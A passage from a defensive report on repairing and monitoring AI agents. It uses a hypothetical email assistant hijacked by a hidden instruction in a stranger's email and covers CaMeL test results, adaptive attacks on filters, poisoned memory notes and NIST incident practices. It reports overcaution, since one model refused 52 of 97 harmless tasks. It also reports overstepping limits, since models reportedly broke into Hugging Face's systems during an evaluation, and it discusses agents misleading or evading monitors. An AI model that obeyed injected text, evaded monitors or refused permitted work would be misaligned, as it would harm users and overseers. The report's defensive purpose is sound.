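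A fixed rule also has to check the right thing. Cursor's list of approved commands did not in CVE-2026-22708, where an attacker could corrupt the agent's environment. A command's effect can depend on settings in that environment, such as where the computer looks for programs, as well as on the command's name. Users had approved the commands assuming those settings were sound.

A list of approved email recipients could fail in the same way. An approved address might forward its mail elsewhere, and the backdoored postmark-mcp tool added its blind copy after the harness had handed it the message. If all outgoing mail must pass through the company's own mail server, a rule there can check every recipient, including blind-copied ones, but it can't check whether an approved address later forwards the message.

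### Restricting the agent's authority

On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. The table groups the main requirements and applies them to the email assistant.

| What the tenets call for | Possible change to the email assistant |
|---|---|
| An identity of the agent's own, traceable to whoever launched it | Logs name the assistant and the employee separately |
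| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | A token covers only the files needed for one request, then expires |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | The employee approves mail to outside addresses |
| Permissions kept separate from the agent's decisions | A fixed rule decides whether a message may leave |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | The harness writes its logs where the assistant has no access |

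A separate identity would not stop the leak, but it would at least let an investigator tell the assistant's actions from the employee's.

Temporary access could stop the leak if it is limited properly. If the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a token that covers only the mailbox would make the search for the salary file fail. But if the model chooses which permissions to request, a hidden instruction can make it request the salary folder too. The harness therefore has to set the limits based on the employee's request, before the model reads any outside mail. This is probably why NIST treats the tenets as a set. It advises combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions to stop a confused-deputy attack.

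The tenets are design advice, and NIST offers no measurements of how much they reduce attacks. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. A practice guide with worked implementations is due later. Until then, a company can shorten the life of its tokens and narrow their scope, but it may depend on its suppliers for a proper agent identity.

People who are constantly asked to approve an agent's actions may start approving them by reflex. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes an August post in which NIST listed overuse of human approval, shared credentials and overly broad access among the bad practices that early agents risk reviving. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the same post, describes an alternative called a "flight plan", in which a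 person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. An employee might allow the assistant to answer scheduling questions from existing clients without attachments, and approve everything else individually.

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already read. In Microsoft's example, a token for posting to Slack is safe for sharing a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control only checks whether the token may post. For the email assistant, the harness could allow outside mail until the assistant opens a confidential file, then require approval for the rest of the session. Most routine replies would then need no approval. The harness would have to apply the same restriction to notes saved in that session, or the file's contents could leak in a later session.

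### What OWASP's Agent Control Standard requires

Each agent platform has its own way of running rules like these. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines a common one. Its first public version, 0.1.0, came out on 27 May 2026, and OWASP (2026) announced it on 2 September as part of its work on AI security. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials but is a separate document.

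OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how policies can work through them. A hook is a point at which the harness pauses and calls other software. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, explains the process for a tool call:

1. The model requests an action, such as sending an email.
2. Before carrying it out, the harness passes the tool's name, its arguments, the agent's identity and earlier turns to a separate "Guardian Agent".
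3. The Guardian permits the action, denies it, modifies it, asks about it or defers it.
4. The harness carries out the decision.

Hooks can also run when a session starts and whenever the agent retrieves documents, creates a sub-agent, or reads or writes memory. The company could therefore use one mechanism to check both outgoing mail and saved notes. The standard also covers records of the agent's actions and a live inventory of its components.

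Fogel, whose employer Pillar Security helped found the project, says that only a small core is mandatory. Features such as the live inventory and tracking where data came from belong to optional profiles. A buyer told that an assistant supports ACS should therefore ask which profiles it implements and which actions trigger a hook.

The standard provides a place to enforce a policy, but someone still has to write a good one. A Guardian that permits every email would not make the assistant safer. If the Guardian is a language model that reads the stranger's message, the same injection might mislead it, so fixed rules are safer for the most serious actions. The roadmap in a copy of the project's README, *Agent Control Standard*, also postpones until version 3 the ability to deny or modify actions directly through MCP and through a similar protocol for communication between agents.

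### CaMeL and the flow of untrusted data

Approval and narrower permissions limit what a hijacked model can do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to prevent outside text from determining the agent's actions at all. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines established methods for tracking information through a program with Willison's earlier proposal to use separate models for planning and reading.

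Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a colleague, Maria, a summary of a client's latest email. In a CaMeL design, the request goes through these steps:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program: fetch the client's latest email, summarise it, send the summary to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text as a variable without showing it to the planning model.
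3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary. The interpreter stores the summary as another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these values against the company's policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.
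6. If the check succeeds, the interpreter sends the summary to Maria.

If the client's email contains an instruction to find the salary file and send it to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may write a bad summary, but it can't search for files, and the program has no step that searches for them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted information determines which sequences of actions are possible.

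An attacker can still influence what happens within the plan. The email could contain false bank details that end up in the summary. If the program forwards urgent messages to the manager, the attacker can make the message look urgent. And if the employee asks the assistant to reply to whatever address is in the email, the attacker can supply the address. The policies in the fifth step are meant to catch dangerous combinations of data and recipient, so the protection depends on how well they are written.

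#### Test results

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than marking outside text, repeating the user's request after that text, or filtering the available tools. When *AutoDojo* compared ten defences on five models, using attacks it generated for each defended agent, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of normal performance on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help much against CaMeL, because the interpreter tracks where text came from instead of judging whether it looks suspicious.

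Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested whether the protection still works when several agents collaborate. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, added an agent to direct them, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of the design.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
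| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their original plans, but the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

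Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any request that puts anything derived from a tool's output in the instruction channel. The email assistant works alone, but its notes could also turn untrusted data into trusted instructions. This would happen if the harness saved text from a stranger's email as a note and showed that note to the planning model the following week. An isolated assistant would have to keep treating such notes as untrusted data.

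These experiments tested only part of the design, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies in the fifth step. The attacks were also fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the benchmark couldn't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding from this result that GPT-5.5 resists attacks in general, and cite large-scale red teaming that found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

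#### The cost in usefulness

On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for groups of agents, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a complete program in advance, although the pattern was not entirely consistent.

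Some of the difficulty comes from missing documentation. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so developers need to describe its format precisely, once for each tool. A more basic limitation is that the plan can't depend freely on what the agent reads. *Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that such designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. An employee who says "deal with the morning's mail" expects the assistant to read each message and decide what it requires. CaMeL could summarise all the messages, but it couldn't devise a suitable new action for each one without letting strangers influence the choice.

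A company that buys a finished assistant usually can't make this repair, because doing so requires control of the harness. But the company can ask the supplier whether outside text ever reaches the model that chooses the actions.

### Model training, filters and adaptive attacks

A supplier can train its model to resist injected instructions, and either the supplier or the company can add a filter that screens incoming text. Both repairs are attractive because they leave the agent's workflow unchanged, but they depend on a model recognising the attack.

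An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied such attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). According to *AutoDojo*, they assumed a very strong attacker with access to the model's internals, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence. Under those conditions, attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against many published defences. People often helped to produce the attacks, so the study is hard to repeat exactly.

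*AutoDojo* tested the same concern in 2026 with a much weaker attacker, who could see only whether an attempt had worked. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts actions and also uses a model to judge instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

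This supports the same conclusion about fixed tests, although it isn't a strict replication because the attacker and the defences differ. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the adaptive attack raised the success rate against PIGuard only from zero to 4.6 per cent. A filter may still be worth having as an extra layer, but PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the completion of normal tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points and resisted attack much better.

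Even a developer's own adaptive test may not be enough to show that a defence works. *AutoDojo* cites a 2020 study that broke 13 defences for image-recognition systems, although the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Developers may not search very hard for ways to break their own work, so an independent tester's failure to break a defence is better evidence.

Training a model to ask before it acts might avoid some of the weaknesses of filters. In the experiments in *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which interrupted the attacks. But *AutoDojo* cites another 2026 study in which models became much easier to hijack once they started seeking clarification. The difference may depend on who answers the question. The harness should send the question to the employee and not let the model look for an answer in the stranger's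 email.

Reviews disagree about whether researchers have neglected defence. Hossain and colleagues found that papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1. Kim and colleagues, who searched a similar period, counted 51 methods of attack and 60 of defence. The reviews used different selection rules, so we can't infer much about the whole field from either ratio. For someone choosing a repair, these counts matter less than whether anyone other than the repair's developers has attacked it.

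### Cleaning up stored state

If the hostile email made the assistant save a false note, the company has to find and delete it. If an attacker may have copied the assistant's tokens, the company has to revoke them and issue new ones. It should fix the vulnerability first, or at least stop the assistant during the clean-up, because the same email could otherwise make the assistant save the note again.

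Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool that checks everything an agent reads from or writes to memory. Depending on the company's policy, the tool allows an entry, removes part of it, quarantines it or blocks it. It also takes snapshots, so an operator can restore the memory to an earlier state. To use a snapshot, the company has to know when the memory was last clean, and it loses every legitimate note saved since then. Recording which email or file each note came from would let the company delete only the affected notes.

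In the project's benchmark of 55 cases, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless entries. With so few harmless cases, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 18 per cent. The benchmark also gives little evidence of whether the tool would catch a well-written false note. The detectors look for signs of injection, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and unusual sizes. A note such as "The finance team now uses this address for contracts" contains none of these in any obvious form. The project leader calls the current rules a first layer, and tests with attackers who know them are still to come.

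Lazer and colleagues note that encryption and access controls reduce the exposure of an agent's memory but can also make retrieval worse. A simpler measure that may work for an office assistant is to save notes only when the employee asks and to show the employee the exact text.

### Two repairs to the email assistant

The company is considering two repairs for the leak. In the first, the harness holds every message to an outside address until the employee approves it. The approval screen shows the recipients and attachments from the message itself, because a hijacked model could describe them falsely. In the second, the supplier rebuilds the assistant along the lines of CaMeL, so that the content of emails can't add steps to the assistant's plan. The table compares what a stranger's email could still cause after each repair.

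| Harm | With approval for outside mail | With isolated message content |
|---|---|---|
| The salary file goes to an outsider | Possible if the employee approves the message | Blocked, unless the employee's request already involves the file and the policies allow the recipient |
| The salary file goes to the wrong colleague | Still possible | Blocked, with the same exception |
| The assistant saves a false note | Still possible | The email can't order a note, but a note the employee requested may contain false information |
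| A summary contains false bank details | Still possible | Still possible |

The approval step also helps with a failure that involves no attacker. If the assistant misreads a request and addresses the file to the wrong client, the employee may notice before it is sent. Isolation wouldn't catch this, because the mistake would be in the plan.

How much approval reduces the risk depends on how carefully the employee checks each message. Suppose a hostile email hijacks the model 5 per cent of the time, and the employee wrongly approves 2 per cent of the resulting messages. Each hostile email then has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak. If attempts are independent, 100 emails have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one leak, compared with more than 99 per cent without approval. In practice, the employee might be more careful after seeing one strange draft and less careful after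 a long day of routine approvals.

The company should add the approval step immediately, since it is cheap and meets the Rule of Two's requirement for human supervision. The company still needs a separate control on notes and on confidential files sent to colleagues. Isolation would suit jobs with predictable steps, such as summarising mail from clients. For open-ended requests, the company would have to either keep the flexible assistant with the approval step or give up some of what the assistant can do.

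### Retesting after the repair

The first retest repeats the original attack under the original conditions. Suppose the attack originally succeeded in ten of 200 attempts, a rate of 5 per cent. If the tester tries the repaired assistant only 20 times, there is a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes even if the repair did nothing. With 200 attempts, that chance falls to less than one in 10,000. If none of the 200 attempts succeeds, the tester can be confident that the repair had some effect, although the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

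The tester should also run the attack with the repair switched off, because the supplier may have updated the model since the first test, and that update might explain the improvement. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack worked only 0.3 per cent of the time with no added defence, so any defence would have appeared to succeed.

The tester counts different things for different repairs. An approval step should reduce completed leaks but not attempted ones, and its test has to include the employees who give the approvals. The company could mix a few disguised hostile drafts with fake files into a normal day's approvals and record how many the employees approve. Isolation should keep the attacker's extra action out of the plan, which the tester can check in the program that the planning model writes.

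The next step is to try variants, preferably written by someone who knows how the repair works but didn't build it. The variants should change more than the wording. For the email assistant, they should include an instruction in an attachment or a tool description, a colleague as the recipient, and a false note that takes effect in a later session. The Cursor case suggests another kind of variant, in which the tester leaves an approved action unchanged but changes the conditions around it. For example, the tester could set an approved address to forward its mail, or replace the mail tool with one that adds a recipient.

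The company should also test ordinary tasks before and after the repair, comparing how many the assistant completes, how often it asks for approval and how long the work takes. Refusals need a separate count. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect this was because the model associated the test environment with attacks. They also removed 29 tasks from AssetOpsBench because no agent could complete them as written. The company can avoid both problems by using real requests from its employees, with the confidential details replaced.

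The company should keep the attacks and the normal tasks as a permanent set of tests and run the full set again whenever the agent gets a new model, tool, permission or type of memory. Some agents, such as Codex, change too often for the company to run the full set every time. For minor releases, it could automatically run just the original attack and its most effective variants. If a supplier can change a hosted model without notice, the company should also run these tests on a schedule.

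### Evidence for closing the case

A programmer needs little evidence to reasonably call an ordinary harness defect fixed. For the search tool, the company should have a test that failed before the repair and passes afterwards, confirmation that the new version is running everywhere, and a check for the same mistake in the other tools.

The leak through a stranger's email needs a fuller record. Before closing the case, the company should have:

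- the cause of the leak, the place of the repair, and the versions of the model, harness and tools it tested
- the number of attempts, attempted leaks and completed leaks, with and without the repair
- the results of variants written by someone who knew about the repair
- the results for normal tasks, including refusals and approvals
- confirmation that it has removed false notes and replaced any exposed credentials
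- a description of the remaining risk, and the name of the person who accepted it
- the changes or events that would reopen the case

The company should use the same evidence to choose the mitigation factor in AIVSS. An approval step that nobody has tested with employees shouldn't count as a strong mitigation, even if it looks sensible.

The status should also describe the repair accurately. If the company requires an employee to approve outside mail, it can close the leak to outsiders as "mitigated" but not as "fixed". The false note and the leak to a colleague need their own entries, which stay open until the company has repaired and tested both problems. The company should reopen the mitigated case if an employee later approves a hostile draft or the supplier replaces the model.

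## Monitoring deployed agents and responding to incidents

Some risk remains when the repaired assistant returns to service, so the company needs records of what the assistant does and why, and a plan for stopping it.

### What to record

Companies usually monitor network traffic, individual computers and logins. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants warned that this monitoring may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In the email assistant leak, it would show a familiar server using a valid token to send an ordinary message. The table lists the additional records an investigator would need.

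| Record | What it should contain | What it would show about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The employee's request and everything else in the prompt, with the source of each part | The stranger's email and its hidden instruction |
| Model and harness | Exact versions and settings | Which configuration to use when repeating the attack |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result and time, including calls that the harness refused | A search for the salary file, then a message with the file attached |
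| Permissions | The token used, on whose behalf, and any approval | The employee's token, and whether the employee approved the message |
| Memory changes | The text of each note, when the assistant saved it and what it came from | Any false note saved in the same run |
| Other systems' records | Mail server and file store logs | Every actual recipient, and which file the assistant opened |

The logged tool calls would reveal the leak, but they would look the same if the employee had wanted to send the file. The investigator therefore has to compare the calls with what the employee asked for. If the employee asked the assistant to deal with the morning's mail and it searched for salaries, something went wrong, and the investigator can find the cause only in the assistant's inputs.

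A leak that starts with a saved note is harder to trace. If the assistant saves a false note from a stranger's email and acts on it a week later, that day's prompt contains the note but not the email. The investigator needs the memory record to find the original email, and a common identifier or reliable timestamps to match the entries.

The mail server's log matters because a tool's report of its own actions can be wrong. For example, postmark-mcp's report left out the blind copy, but the server that delivered the message would have had a record of the extra recipient.

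Logging only what people ask an agent to do would miss most of what it does. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. In the company's research, coding agents received about 132,000 requests over four weeks and requested about 1.28 million commands in response, or nearly ten per request.

In guidance published in May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest logging reasoning traces too, as Reed Smith explains. These traces are the text that a model writes while working out what to do. They can help an investigator find when the assistant adopted the stranger's goal, but a model's stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong, so the tool calls are better evidence of what happened. The agencies also suggest combining the logs of individual agents into one that people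 can read.

### Who keeps the records, and for how long

Full prompts would contain much of the office's correspondence. MeriTalk reports that participants at the NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The company could delete the full text after a few weeks, keep the tool calls and message identifiers for longer, and suspend deletion when it suspects an incident. Message identifiers alone would not be enough, because the original email might be gone before anyone looks for it.

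Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control some of the evidence, such as technical records, or be the only ones able to make a repair. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to cover incident notices, audit rights and access to evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) also separates the responsibilities of providers and customers. A company buying an email assistant should ask whether it can export the full prompts and whether the supplier records changes to the model, because the supplier may no longer have the data after a leak.

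### Noticing an incident while it is happening

Logs help an investigation afterwards, but to stop a leak in progress, a person or a monitor has to check them as they come in. Suppose the company's assistants send 10,000 messages a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them. Staff would get 50 false alarms a day. If a real leak happened once every 20 working days, they would see about 1,000 false alarms for each leak and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

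A narrower rule would produce fewer alarms. The harness could raise an alarm only when a single run reads outside mail, opens a confidential file and then tries to send something outside the company. Another option is a canary, a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The company could put a fake salary file among the real ones and raise an alarm if it appears in outgoing mail, but not if it only appears in search results, since a harmless search for payroll documents might find it.

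These measures are reasonable guesses more than established practice. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring deployed AI systems, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

### The Key Practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US administration's term for AI in general. The 14-page document sets out ten voluntary practices in five phases, which the National Law Review summarises:

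| Phase | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

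The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA singles out agents that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company that uses an AI office assistant can also apply many of the practices.

To prepare for incidents, operators should give agents the least access they need, use infrastructure only once where possible, and route necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They should design these controls expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should check particularly carefully whether an agent can copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and whether it can run a model without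 being monitored. They should also run drills, score the severity of incidents, use outside auditors and give other people a way to report problems. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a run starts, although one assessment can cover several runs.

**Detect.** Operators define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the harness, the computers and the network. An agent should have no access to the monitors or their logs. Operators should also test their monitors by attacking them, because an agent's output may contain text intended to mislead a monitor. For example, such text could mislead a language model that reviews the email assistant's logs.

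When responding to an incident, operators keep enough evidence to reconstruct the agent's actions, including those that a control rejected. People verify the important facts, and models from a different family than the agent's model cross-check them. Operators stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agent accessed, and remove anything that would let it resume, such as a backdoor in code. Shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. If logging fails for an office assistant, limiting it to drafting might be an acceptable response.

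To recover from an incident, the operator rebuilds the system from verified versions of the model, harness and tools, and patches or reports any vulnerability the agent used. Before restarting the system, the operator checks that the monitors, network limits, permissions and shutdown controls work. If the incident happened while the model was still learning, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, penalising the model only when a monitor catches it might teach it to avoid the monitor.

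**Report.** Operators notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if those systems were only a step towards another target. They meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses. Finally, they share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The practices are sensible, but the agencies don't say how fast a shutdown should be or how many attacks a monitor should catch, so two operators could both claim to follow them while having very different levels of protection. The National Law Review expects the document to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, in which case the missing details could matter in court.

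### Security attacks and uninstructed actions

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or controls the operator uses to limit the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an SI control incident.

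The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. By the October definition, this was a control incident for OpenAI and a conventional security breach for Hugging Face.

Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary supplied the instruction. The leak of the salary file is therefore not a control incident, even though neither the employee nor the company wanted it. The same applies to a model that behaves badly because someone planted a backdoor in it.

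Ordinary cybersecurity guidance can cover the leak. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories at NIST's May workshop. The first is "AI under attack", with prompt injection as an example. The second is harm from misuse or malfunction "aside from compromise of security properties". Applied to the three ways in which the salary file could reach the wrong person, the definitions give these results:

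| Event | Control incident? | NIST's proposed category |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant send the file to a stranger | No, an adversary instructed it | AI under attack |
| The assistant misreads a request and sends the file to the wrong client | Possibly, if the action is significant and breaks a rule that limits the task | Unclear |
| The search tool shows the file to an employee who lacks permission | No, the fault is in the tool's code | Unclear, though ordinary security guidance applies |

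The misread request seems to fit neither category. It doesn't fit the heading of the first because nobody attacked the assistant. The wording of the second seems to exclude it because the file lost its confidentiality, which is a security property. The categories were only proposals, and NIST could remove the gap by classifying incidents by whether there was an attacker and, separately, by the kind of harm.

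The BeyondTrust article objects that attacks and uninstructed actions are hard to tell apart in practice. At the start of an incident, investigators know which identity an agent used, what that identity could access and what the agent did, but often not why it acted. The objection seems right, although BeyondTrust sells identity security and has a commercial interest in making it. If the harness didn't record the text of incoming emails, investigators might never learn whether an instruction existed. An action prompted by an old note could look uninstructed until someone traced the note to its source.

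The company's first response should therefore be the same however the incident is classified. It has to stop outgoing mail, preserve the logs and revoke any credentials that may be exposed, whether the assistant obeyed a stranger or misread its user. The classification matters later, when the company chooses a repair and decides which authorities to inform.

### Containing the email assistant

Disconnecting one server may not contain an agent, because the agent can act through many connected services. Participants at the NIST workshop wanted responders to base their response on what an agent is authorised to do. The company with the email assistant could disable its mail tool for everyone and keep the search tool running. It should then look for the same hostile email in other mailboxes, since every employee's assistant has the same vulnerability.

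Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for AWS customers, recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what a company can isolate without stopping its business, and the consequences of doing nothing. He also advises listing the identities that agents use and mapping where their data goes before an incident happens. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't see how far an incident has spread may shut down more than it needs to. Better logs could therefore make a shutdown less disruptive.

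A company that stores credentials may need others to revoke them. The BeyondTrust article mentions OpenCode, whose hosted service stored customers' keys for other companies' models. OpenCode told some customers that their keys had been exposed, and said the problem affected 1.4 per cent of users. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the companies that had issued the keys could cancel them, and the account holders, who might not have known about the leak, had to request it.

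### The objection about affected third parties

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the Key Practices pay too little attention to identity logs and to the organisations that an agent harms. Such an organisation has no direct access to the operator's prompts or reasoning traces, so it has to start from its own records of which accounts and tokens were used and what was done with them. Parnes is a co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies to collect and analyse more of this evidence.

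The criticism of how the practices treat third parties is only partly fair. The eighth practice tells operators to notify third parties and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But this only helps if the operator notices the incident and cooperates. If a stranger's email made one company's assistant attack a client's system, the client might see the intrusion first, with only its own logs as evidence and no idea that an agent was involved.

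The two vendors disagree about identity. The BeyondTrust article calls identity the strongest part of the document, although the agencies rarely use the word. The practices cover restricting access and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov notes that the document refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. These measures mostly help the operator control its own agent and don't give an outside victim a way to distinguish an agent's requests from a person's.

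The agencies' stated scope answers much of the objection, because they wrote for organisations training and evaluating agents. Victims can use NIST's general guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson (2026) writes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that this guidance is for every organisation's incident response teams and doesn't assume the defenders use AI. A breached company can follow it whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

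NIST also plans to revise that guidance, according to Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop of more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST may also update its log management guidance and is considering how organisations should share technical evidence. This work could fill the gap that Parnes identifies, but the report sets no deadlines, so companies can't wait for it before deciding what to record.

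### Learning from an incident

Suppose a busy employee approves a hostile draft, and the salary file goes to a stranger. After containing the leak, the company should turn the incident into a new test. It can copy the email, replace the confidential details, and add the attack and a few variants to its permanent test set. The test should include the conditions that made the employee careless, such as a long queue of routine approvals.

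The Key Practices suggest replaying an incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it. For an agent, this takes two tests. The company can feed the recorded tool calls into the repaired harness, where one replay per call should be enough if a fixed rule decides what to block. The company also has to give the model the email again, over many runs, and measure how often it follows the email's instructions.

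After the incident, the company should also check its earlier classification and score, because the first analyst might have missed a tool description or saved note involved in the leak. A real attack also makes the repair more urgent under SSVC, although it barely changes the AIVSS score. If the attack took a path that wasn't on the company's map, the company should correct the map too.

When the company reopens the old repair case, it might block confidential attachments instead of asking employees to notice them. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the company should report it so that the supplier can fix it for other customers and consider a CVE record. The company should treat near misses the same way, because even when the harness blocks an attempt to send the salary file, a stranger's email has still gained control of the model.

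The Key Practices come closest to connecting these steps. They call for an after-action report, a repair or report of any vulnerability the agent used, and a record of the remaining risk. But the replay is a check before restarting, and a company also needs to repeat it whenever the model or harness changes. As Fidelis Security points out, NIST's general guidance treats improvement as continuous, so lessons should lead to changes throughout the response, not just after a final meeting. Both documents are voluntary, so neither requires a private company to turn an incident into a new test or repair.

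Classification has the least support. Participants at the NIST workshop were still asking for consistent terms and a common format for incident reports. For now, a company has to make its own rule, such as keeping an incident open until someone has added a test, checked the classification and assigned any repair, or has recorded why a skipped step wasn't necessary.

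## Whether one framework covers the whole process

A company that took the salary leak through all seven steps would need a threat-modelling method, a benchmark, a classification, a scoring formula, a record format and incident guidance, mostly from different publishers. Researchers often object that no single framework covers everything, but whether they are right depends on what a framework has to cover. The version of this claim published in January 2026 is not about the seven steps.

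### What Lazer and colleagues found

Lazer and colleagues concluded that no single framework connects autonomy, lifecycle risks and runtime enforcement in "one integrated stack". Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person. Lifecycle risks arise at different stages of an agent's development and use, from collecting training data to daily operation. Runtime enforcement is software that permits or blocks actions while the agent runs.

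The evidence is a reading of published frameworks, summarised in a ten-row table. NVIDIA's framework ties safeguards to an agent's level of autonomy but has little detail on risks from interactions between agents. Another model sorts threats and defences by whether they affect an agent's perception, reasoning, action or memory, but doesn't adjust safeguards to the agent's level of autonomy. Governance frameworks leave enforcement to other systems, and enforcement systems rely on somebody having already written the right policies.

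These descriptions support the conclusion reasonably well. But Lazer and colleagues don't say what a framework must do to count as integrated, so another reviewer couldn't repeat the check. Their table also omits MAESTRO, although their text describes it as covering models, data flows, orchestration, infrastructure and governance.

The finding by Lazer and colleagues concerns the agent's lifecycle, whereas the seven steps follow a flaw, so the finding can't show whether any framework covers the path from discovery to verified repair. A supplier could match the email assistant's safeguards to its autonomy, protect it at every stage of development and block forbidden tool calls, yet have no way to record a flaw, score it or decide that it is fixed. A supplier could also handle every reported flaw well without grading its agents' autonomy.

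### A test for integration

A document could have a chapter on each of the seven steps and still leave the company to work out how they connect. In an integrated framework, the result of one step determines what happens in the next. Five conditions make this testable:

| Condition | What it means for the salary leak |
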